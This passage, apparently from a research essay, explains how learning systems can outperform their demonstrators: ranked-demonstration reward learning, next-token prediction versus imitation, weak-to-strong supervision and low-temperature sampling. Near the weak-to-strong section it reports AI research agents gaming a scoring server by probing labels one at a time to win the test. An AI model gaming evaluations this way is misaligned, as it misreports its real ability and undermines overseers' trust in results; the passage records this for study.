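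Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they recorded 12 demonstrations by a partly trained agent and ranked them by their true scores, which gave 66 pairwise comparisons. They hid the on-screen score so the network could not read it. The table compares the best demonstration, T-REX, and a form of behaviour cloning. The learners' scores are averages from the best of three training runs.

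| Game | Best demonstration | Behaviour cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, where the player clears bricks with a ball, the learned reward depended mainly on the remaining bricks. An agent that maximises this reward can keep clearing bricks long after the best demonstration has ended.

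This works if whatever makes a mediocre demonstration better than a bad one also makes an excellent one better than a mediocre one. The assumption failed in Hero, a maze game with several objectives, and T-REX scored zero. T-REX also did poorly on two similar games when Brown and colleagues tested it on demonstrations by novice human players. On the other three games in that test, it scored far higher than the best human demonstration, for example 20,000 compared with 4,210 in Video Pinball.

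T-REX can succeed in a game without inferring the goal well. In Q*bert, its learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the agent happened to find a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

The rankings do not have to be perfect. When online workers compared videos of the demonstrations, their majority judgments were right 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. But a system can only learn from rankings the value of things that differ between demonstrations. If the chess beginner loses both knights in every game, it cannot learn what a knight is worth from a ranking of her games.

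*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removes the need for people to supply the ranking. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions. It ranks the noisier behaviour lower and passes the ranking to T-REX. This assumes that added noise makes behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from demonstrators of different skill, warns that this assumption may not hold in complex tasks.

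D-REX's assumption that adding noise makes behavior worse is reasonable for someone whose errors are small and random. If a driver wobbles slightly around the middle of the lane, noise increases the wobble, and D-REX can infer that less wobble would be better still. The assumption fails when the mistake is systematic. The chess beginner picks the dangerous square 80% of the time, while a clone that chooses between the two squares at random picks it only 50% of the time, so noise improves her play on this choice. D-REX still ranks the random clone lower, and the ranking counts as evidence that the dangerous square is good. Noise would make her play worse overall, so D-REX could still improve other parts of her game.

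### Language models as a source of assumptions

Armstrong later suggested that language models learn normative assumptions from human writing and can use them to infer goals from behaviour. The theorem still holds, but the model supplies the assumptions that the behaviour lacks.

The suggestion came in reply to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think the world chess champion Garry Kasparov was trying to lose, and won by mistake, when he beat the computer Deep Blue in a 1997 game. Armstrong agreed, but recalled playing chess against his young daughter, trying to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failing. The context makes one explanation ridiculous and the other plausible, and an observer has to know what the context means.

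Armstrong then gave GPT-3 both situations. It answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win when the match was for a large prize, but probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter to enjoy chess when she was the opponent. These answers are sensible, especially from a model that is now very old, but the cases are easy. A written description also often contains much of the interpretation already. Someone who writes that the office worker pours coffee "out of habit" has already identified which choices are mistakes. Given only a list of the drinks poured, a model might well infer that the worker prefers coffee.

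A commenter proposed using the model in the other direction, to predict how someone with a given goal would behave, reasoning that people describe behaviour more reliably than motives. Suppose a model estimates that a beginner trying to win would move into a fork in 60% of the positions that allow one. A beginner trying to lose might do so in only 30%, because there are quicker ways to lose, such as giving away the queen. Each fork would then double the odds that the beginner is trying to win. The language model serves as the planner, and its estimates of how people err come from what people have written.

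Those estimates are weakest where people do not recognise their own errors. For centuries, doctors treated many illnesses by draining patients' blood. A language model trained only on the medical writing of that time would correctly infer that doctors wanted their patients to recover, but it would probably count bloodletting as skilled treatment. But a system that pursued the patients' recovery and checked the results could still discover the mistake, because recovery is observable.

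There is no such check when people are wrong about what is worth wanting. If nearly everyone who writes about careers admires people who give up their friendships for work, a model may infer that those people want to make that choice. Later observations may never contradict this, even if those people would regret the choice on reflection. Armstrong raised a related concern that a model may use a phrase such as "human flourishing" fluently in text without applying it to the world as people would, especially in situations nobody has written about.

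Most recent evidence on whether language models share people's sense of which goals are worth pursuing is indirect. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player chose which of six potions to attempt and then guessed the recipe. People gradually explored different potions and varied in how they did so. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little.

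The experiment tested which goals the models chose for themselves, and a model could choose unusual goals while still understanding human ones. In a variation that came closer to testing this understanding, Molinaro and colleagues described the original study to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and told them to respond as its student participants would. This brought the models' choices only slightly closer to people's.

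A direct test would show a model people's flawed attempts at something and ask what they were trying to do. The experimenters would have to know the answer, most simply by assigning the goal themselves, as in Lunar Lander. Such a test could measure how well a model recognises clumsy flying or bad chess, but not how well it judges what people want from their lives, because for that the experimenters would need their own account of which of those people's choices were mistakes.

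## What a text predictor can know beyond what its writers could do

Predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it, so training keeps rewarding a language model for greater ability even after it has passed human level. The model won't necessarily write better than people do, because the loss rewards accurate prediction of the next words, even when a person would have written something false.

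### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to people who thought that a system trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. He argued that GPTs, the family of models behind ChatGPT, are predictors rather than imitators.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. But a model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest. If it assigns equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first prime is log 21 ≈ 3.04. A model that can factor the product has a loss close to zero. He did not expect GPTs to factor products of large primes, but one that could would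 have a lower loss.

The example is compatible with the argument that a perfect imitator scores exactly what its demonstrators score. The writer already knew the primes, so the right factors follow every product in the training data, as if the writer were brilliant at factoring. A perfect imitator would match that record, so it could factor numbers that the writer could not.

Predicting text is harder than writing it wherever writers know something that the preceding text does not reveal. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the methods. Writers can also spend days on a passage, while a model predicts each token with a fixed amount of computation. Yudkowsky imagines asking someone to make up random words. The speaker can say anything, but a predictor that gave the fourth word a 20% probability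 after hearing the first three would have to infer who was speaking and how that person invents words.

He makes a similar point about mistakes. An actress playing a careless person has to work out which mistakes that person would make, but she doesn't have to be careless herself.

### Whether trained models think beyond their writers

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, agreed that prediction isn't capped at human level, but objected that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of how capable a system trained to do it is. Human brains also predict what we will see and hear next, and doing that perfectly would require understanding almost everything in the observable universe. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and the difficulty of that task is no evidence of how clever they are.

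Kulveit focuses on how a system with limited computing power uses it. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is to repeat the process that caused it. A model could ignore the opponent's replies, as the chess beginner does, and so predict that she will move her knight into a fork. It would then be no better than she is at noticing forks, and would have none of the actress's extra skill.

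Christiano made a similar objection with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but someone who ignores the message and picks at random wins a third of the time. That player's skill therefore can't be inferred from the difficulty of perfect play. Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had meant only to refute the claim that imitation has a ceiling, a claim Kulveit also rejects.

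Christiano thought that the loss function also left open how a model reaches its answers. It might work out an answer in its own way and use it to predict what a person would say, or it might reach the answer only by predicting, step by step, how a person would reason. He suggested testing this by asking a model to predict how a news story turns out, and then asking it to predict a person's reasoning about the same story. If the reasoning leads to better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps.

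He expected direct prediction to be better in some ways, because models learn patterns in news stories that people have not noticed. But he thought following human steps was generally more useful for economically valuable work. Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of following human steps.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) give some evidence on how models reach their answers in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

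A person decoding the messages letter by letter would do about equally well on both kinds, so GPT-4 was not simply reproducing human steps. It had not found a better method either, and seems to have relied partly on what people tend to write. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and note that asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do.

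### Language models against people at next-word prediction

By 2022, even small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to read passages from the web and guess each next token, showing them the right answer after every guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant.

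Practice made little difference. Seven people each spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses, and they still scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

A language model's training loss depends on the probabilities it assigns to tokens, not just on whether its top guess is right. In a second experiment, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one from a small language model, and estimated how likely each was to be the original. Shlegeris and colleagues used these estimates to calculate people's perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that a predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. People did worse than a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, though partly because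 they are bad at expressing their beliefs as accurate probabilities.

Training had made GPT-2 better than people at predicting text, but it was still much worse at writing coherently. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including those with rare names or odd formatting. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

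### Why hidden knowledge does not surface by itself

Suppose a model's training data include centuries of astronomical records, with a pattern in them that no astronomer has noticed. Cunningham compares two prompts that someone might give it:

- "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?"
- "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be"

Someone who uses the accepted theory would probably write the answer to the question, so the model will use that theory too. The other prompt is the start of an entry in an observation log, and what comes next depends on where Venus was, so the model will do best by following the true pattern. If the theory puts Venus 40° from the Sun on that date and the true pattern puts it at 42°, then to predict the text well the model should answer the question with 40°, even though that is wrong about Venus, and write 42° in the log.

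Anyone who prefers the observation log assumes that observers make fewer mistakes than theorists. If the observers' instrument reads 1° too high, the model will write 43° when the true value is 42°. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, an accurate prediction still shows a diamond. Many questions, such as which careers are worth choosing, also have no observation log.

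Cunningham suggests that scientists could collect a model's predictions and look for the pattern in them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. The researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated records of planets orbiting stars. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

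Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force from the two masses and the distance between them, so a model that had learned the law should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

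The result may depend on how much of each orbit the model could see. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that a model with a long record of past positions learned to predict as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, from the shape of the orbit. When the researchers limited it to the last two positions, it learned a Newtonian model instead. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's location and how fast it is moving, which are needed to apply Newton's laws. With a longer record, the model could predict accurately without using those laws. These were small models trained only on orbits, so the experiments do not settle what large language models learn, but they do show that a model can predict accurately without containing an explanation that anyone could extract.

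### Asking for an author better than any who exists

If a model writes as the likely author would, a user might try to describe a better author. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution and continued with generalities. This was a reasonable prediction, because a paper with that title would probably not contain a solution.

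They then changed the heading to label the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation. This time the model generated text that claimed a full solution and described what the report would cover. The new heading made a confident report more likely, but the researchers could not tell whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a prediction of what such a report would claim.

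If nobody alive could solve the problem, a model that predicts present-day writing will not produce a solution, even if it could work one out. The user can add details that make a real solution more likely, such as enthusiastic reviews by named experts, but the model may explain these details in other ways. Suppose it considers three explanations for the document, with these relative weights:

| Explanation | Before the reviews | After three reviews |
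|---|---|---|
| The document is a joke or fiction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A person has found a real solution | 1 | 1,000 |
| An AI system has found a real solution | 1 | 1,000 |

If such a review is ten times as likely when the solution is real, each one multiplies the weight of a real solution by 10. After three reviews, the chance that the author is a person with a real solution has risen from about 0.1% to a third. More reviews would rule out the joke but could never raise that chance above one half, because they do not distinguish a human author from an AI system. This worries Hubinger and colleagues because the hypothetical AI author might have harmful aims, and an accurate prediction of its writing would then serve them.

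Another idea is to ask the model for a document from the future, when researchers will presumably know more. Hubinger and colleagues found signs that models of the time treated such documents as fiction. One model often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but classified the same articles as authentic when they had earlier dates. Developers could label training documents with their true dates and sources, or train on documents in chronological order, so that the model learns to predict later writing. But the future may also contain more AI authors, so the model might still be predicting what an AI would write rather than a human researcher.

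Even if a model predicts text as though the description of a genius author were true, its training text has no examples of what that author would write. It contains only descriptions of geniuses, mostly by people who were not geniuses, so the training loss does not determine what the model will produce.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Fine-tuning is another way to draw out what a model knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model could outperform a weaker one that had supplied all its labels. The weak model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

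1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and let it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. Fine-tune a large pre-trained model, the student, on these labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

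If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the value is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every test. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, which is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

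The student can outperform its supervisor because pre-training has already given it much of the knowledge it needs, and the labels mainly indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited labels, ordinary training should lead to perfect imitation and a score of 0. They saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, before it had finished one pass through the data.

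To counter this, they changed the loss to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the largest student and the weakest supervisor, the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change builds in an error model, which assumes that the supervisor is probably wrong when a confident student disagrees with it. The change did not help everywhere, and it slightly lowered scores for smaller students.

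The pattern of the supervisor's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets 30% of them wrong at random. The right answer is still the more probable label on every question, so a student that learns these probabilities and picks the more likely answer will always be right. If the supervisor instead gets the longest 30% of questions wrong, the student can predict the errors from a question's length and will learn to repeat them. In experiments with artificial labels, Burns and colleagues found that students far outperformed supervisors whose errors were random, but barely improved on supervisors whose errors they could easily predict.

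*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions have to ensure that the student departs from its supervisor in the right direction, because a student that disagrees with a perfect supervisor can only be worse.

The students' pre-training data may also have included human answers to similar questions, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Burns and colleagues checked this with a model that had learned from images without any labels. Its supervisor, an older image classifier, labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2%, closing about 42% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling of 74.9%. This is good evidence that weak labels can draw out knowledge that was never put into words in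 a model's training data.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents to look for better methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They returned to the task of predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, pairing a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They recovered 97% within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

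One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example and combines this with the student's initial predictions. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time on some kind of example and prefers response A, while the student gives B an 80% chance of being better. The weights are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for B and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for A, so the probability that B is better is about 73%. The student then trains on the corrected probabilities, and the process repeats. The method isn't given the right answers, so it can correct the supervisor only if the student's initial predictions are reasonably good.

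The agents had indirect access to the right answers while they searched for methods. They could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. Some changed one answer at a time and used the score to find the correct label. In another test, an agent ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to each maths problem, which was usually right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified entries that gamed the tests. But even the legitimate methods were selected using correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

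Applying the methods to new tasks was therefore a better test. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in judging solutions to maths problems and 47% in judging code. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made the results on code worse.

Wen and colleagues also applied the method that estimates the supervisor's errors to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The model's initial predictions about which response was better were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of obtaining those predictions, so a better way might still make the method work.

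Neither study used human supervisors, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the results too optimistic. In their experiments, larger student models copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, perhaps because language models have trouble predicting each other's mistakes. A model pre-trained on human text has had far more practice predicting human mistakes, so it may copy a human supervisor's errors much more readily.

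## How a model trained on many people can beat each of them

A model that learns from many people can also gain from the differences between them, because they make different mistakes and know different things. Zhang and colleagues proved that if everyone is equally likely to answer every question, a model that perfectly imitates the whole group gets only the group's average score. Transcendence, which means scoring higher than every demonstrator, therefore requires more than perfect imitation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes three ways to achieve it, which closely match mechanisms Cunningham described in 2023.

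| What the model does | Name in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* | Cunningham's name | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the most common answer | Skill denoising | Noise | People make different mistakes |
| Answers each question as its specialists would | Skill selection | Specialisation | People write mostly about what they know |
| Combines facts that no single person holds together | Skill generalisation | Interpolation | The facts fit together in a way the model can learn |

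### Lowering the temperature

Averaging works for numerical answers, such as the number of beans in a jar, but nobody can average two chess moves. A model can instead favour the moves that people choose most often. Low-temperature sampling does this by changing the learned probabilities before the model draws its output:

new probability ∝ p^(1/τ)

p is the original probability and τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the model almost always picks its most probable option.

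In a hypothetical chess position, 40% of players find the right move and 20% make each of three different blunders. At τ = 0.25 the exponent is 4, so the right move gets a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and each blunder gets 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The right move's share is 84%. If the other 60% of players all make the same blunder, its weight is 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, and the right move's share falls to 16%.

| Temperature | Chance of the right move, three different blunders | Chance of the right move, one shared blunder |
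|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

The players are equally accurate in both cases. Lowering the temperature helps in one case and hurts in the other because it relies on the assumption, shared with Boltzmann rationality, that rare choices are mistakes. An ordinary imitator of the chess beginner keeps her knight safe 20% of the time, but lowering the temperature to τ = 0.25 reduces this to 0.4%.

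Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats every demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it beats them when it always picks its most probable option. Their formula uses e^(p/τ) instead of p^(1/τ), which gives different percentages but the same choice as τ approaches zero.

A model can sometimes outperform a person even when it is trained on that person alone. For example, someone who picks at random among ten options 90% of the time and otherwise picks the best one is right only 19% of the time. But they pick each wrong option just 9% of the time, so a model that always picks their most probable option is always right. This works only if the mistakes are random. If someone gives the same wrong answer every time, the right answer never appears in their data, and the model can correct the mistake only with other people's answers.

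Two people can correct each other even if both are usually wrong. Suppose one player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise plays blunder A, while another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise plays blunder B. The right move is then the most common in their combined record, at 40% compared with 30% for each blunder.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels of difficulty. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

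At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player with a 500-point lead on the similar Elo scale can expect about 95% of the points. These two models exceeded their best demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its best demonstrators.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers analysed 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gain was much larger in a few positions, sometimes more than 5 percentage points. That fits a common pattern among weak players, who may play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If few others would make the same blunder, the low-temperature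 model avoids it.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just random mistakes. To check the diversity of the data, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose.

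This is fairly weak support, because the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game and counts variety among good moves as well as among blunders. Alternatively, a model of this size may be unable to learn to play much above 1500 from the text of games, whatever the players' level. Training a larger model on the same games would help show which explanation is right.

The researchers also warn that the experiment provides no evidence that a model can find novel solutions that a human expert could not. The models reached a rating of 1500 by making fewer errors, and many people play at that level.

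The effect had already appeared in Maia, a set of nine chess programs trained to imitate players at different levels. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. But Maia still makes many human-like blunders. Even when a person blunders as badly as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time.

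### A hundred experts who are usually wrong

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tests the same mechanism on facts. The researchers created about 54,500 facts about fictional people, places and things, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". They simulated experts who each believed the true version of some facts and a false version of the rest, made by swapping one of the two names for a random name of the same kind. The experts wrote 10 million short paragraphs, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on them.

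With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. On a typical fact, about 20 experts give the correct name and the other 80 spread their answers over many wrong ones, so the correct name can still be the most common answer.

The number of experts mattered because each expert's false beliefs stayed the same throughout. With only a few experts, a wrong answer can easily tie with the right one or beat it. The researchers also drew each expert's errors independently, whereas real people read the same books and repeat each other's mistakes.

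### When people make the same mistake

Chess records show that human errors cluster in difficult positions. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have calculated the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock.

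How much this clustering harms a vote depends on how many wrong moves are available. In many of these positions exactly one legal move is a blunder, so everyone who errs makes the same mistake. Many others have exactly one right move, so the errors can be spread across the remaining moves.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the limit on majority voting between a right and a wrong answer. Let S stand for whatever the voters have in common on a question, such as a textbook they all read, and let p(S) be each voter's chance of being right given S. Apart from this common influence, the voters err independently. As the number of voters grows,

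P(majority is wrong) → P(p(S) < ½)

For example, a popular textbook might be misleading on 15% of questions. If students are right 30% of the time on those questions and 80% of the time on the rest, the average student scores 72.5%. A very large group that votes scores 85%, and adding more students can't raise this because voting lowers accuracy on the misleading questions from 30% to zero. The correlation between whether two students are right is about 0.16. By another formula in *Odds Law*, the vote share of even a huge class is therefore no steadier than that of 1 / 0.16, or about six, independent voters.

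### Low temperatures and voting in language models

A language model's answer consists of many tokens, and developers usually apply the temperature to each token separately. This can favor wrong solutions that share a first step, even when each is less common than the right solution. Suppose 40% of solutions to an equation begin with a substitution and reach the right answer, while the other 60% begin by squaring both sides and then split evenly between two wrong answers. At τ = 0.25, the model makes the substitution only 16% of the time, because squaring is the more common first step. Applying the exponent 1/τ = 4 to whole solutions gives weights of 0.4⁴ for the right one and 0.3⁴ for each wrong one, so the model produces the right solution 61% of the time.

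*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) presents an approximate way of doing this, called power sampling. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved with each method. The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems with known answers, whereas the two sampling methods worked without known answers or further training.

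| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature, token by token | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from lowering the temperature. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the theory behind power sampling explains the rest. They found that such methods do not reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A much simpler procedure, which keeps the most probable partial answers and discards the others, reproduced most of the gains of one later version of power sampling. Fine-tuning models to match the intended distribution more closely gave higher accuracy than ordinary low-temperature sampling only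 if the model was already reasonably good at the task.

Talwar and colleagues also connect sharpening to reinforcement learning. In the earlier formula for training from an existing policy π₀, if the reward is r = β(1/τ − 1) log π₀, the best policy is proportional to π₀^(1/τ). Lowering the temperature for whole answers is therefore equivalent to rewarding the model for answers that were already probable under π₀.

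None of these results compares a model with the people who wrote its training text, so they don't show transcendence. Some of the gain may come from removing the model's own random errors, since a model that fits its data imperfectly makes mistakes that the writers didn't make. The same is true of a test by Zhang and colleagues in which lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles.

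Asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer has much the same effect as a very low temperature applied to whole answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried this method with five models on yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. They also pooled the models' answers and weighted votes by confidence. No method consistently beat a single answer, and on future events every method did about as well as chance.

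Yes-or-no questions are probably not the most favourable setting for voting, although the researchers describe them that way. They have only one wrong answer, so all errors go to that answer, and the right one needs more than half of the votes to win. Mathematics problems usually have many possible wrong answers, which may help to explain why sharpening worked better there. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead credit automatic checkers that filter out wrong answers, but power sampling raised mathematics scores without a checker.

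Models may make the same errors even when they have more options to choose from. On mathematics problems that several models got wrong, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on multiple-choice questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

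People's errors may coincide less often than models' errors do. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35, even though there was no right answer. Shared beliefs from human text therefore can't be the only reason models agree.

### Answering as a specialist would

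A low-temperature model trained on specialists' writing can outperform each of them, even if they all write about every subject equally often. Zhang and colleagues proved this for specialists who are always right on their own subject and guess at random elsewhere. With three specialists, three equally common subjects and four-option questions, each specialist scores 1 on their own subject and 0.25 on the others, for an average of 0.5. In their combined answers, the right option has a probability of ½ and each wrong option has ⅙, so a model that always picks the most probable option is always right.

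If outsiders share a misconception instead of guessing, two of the three specialists give the same wrong answer to every question, and the low-temperature model is always wrong. The model can still learn the right answer through skill selection if the people who know it do most of the writing.

Selection can work without lowering the temperature, as in the earlier example of a doctor and a lawyer who each average 0.6 but mostly write about their own subjects. For two experts a and b, let r_a(x) be a's expected reward on question x, and g(a|x) the share of training answers to x that a wrote. According to the proof in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a perfect imitator beats a if

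E[g(b|x) · (r_b(x) − r_a(x))] > 0

and beats b if the same inequality holds with a and b swapped. To compare the model with the doctor, let b be the lawyer, who writes 20% of the medical answers and scores 0.6 lower on them, but writes 80% of the legal answers and scores 0.6 higher. The average is (0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.18, which is the model's lead over the doctor.

Adding the two inequalities gives the condition that the paper states as a theorem:

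E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

This condition means that people tend to write more where they are better. It is necessary for the model to beat each of them, but not sufficient. Suppose the doctor scored 0.9 on both subjects, the lawyer scored 0.3 on both, and the doctor wrote 80% of all answers. The condition would hold, but the model would score 0.78, below the doctor's 0.9.

The researchers tested selection by dividing their fictional facts into 5,000 subjects. An expert with accuracy s on a subject writes down each fact about that subject with probability αs + (1 − α). Experts write about everything equally often when α = 0, and never write about subjects on which they are always wrong when α = 1.

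When outsiders share a false belief, a small change in α can determine whether the model repeats it. Suppose one specialist knows a fact and nine outsiders have the same misconception about it. At α = 0.8, the outsiders write 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 false statements for every true one, so a low-temperature model repeats the misconception. At α = 0.9, they write 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 false statements for every true one, so the model states the fact.

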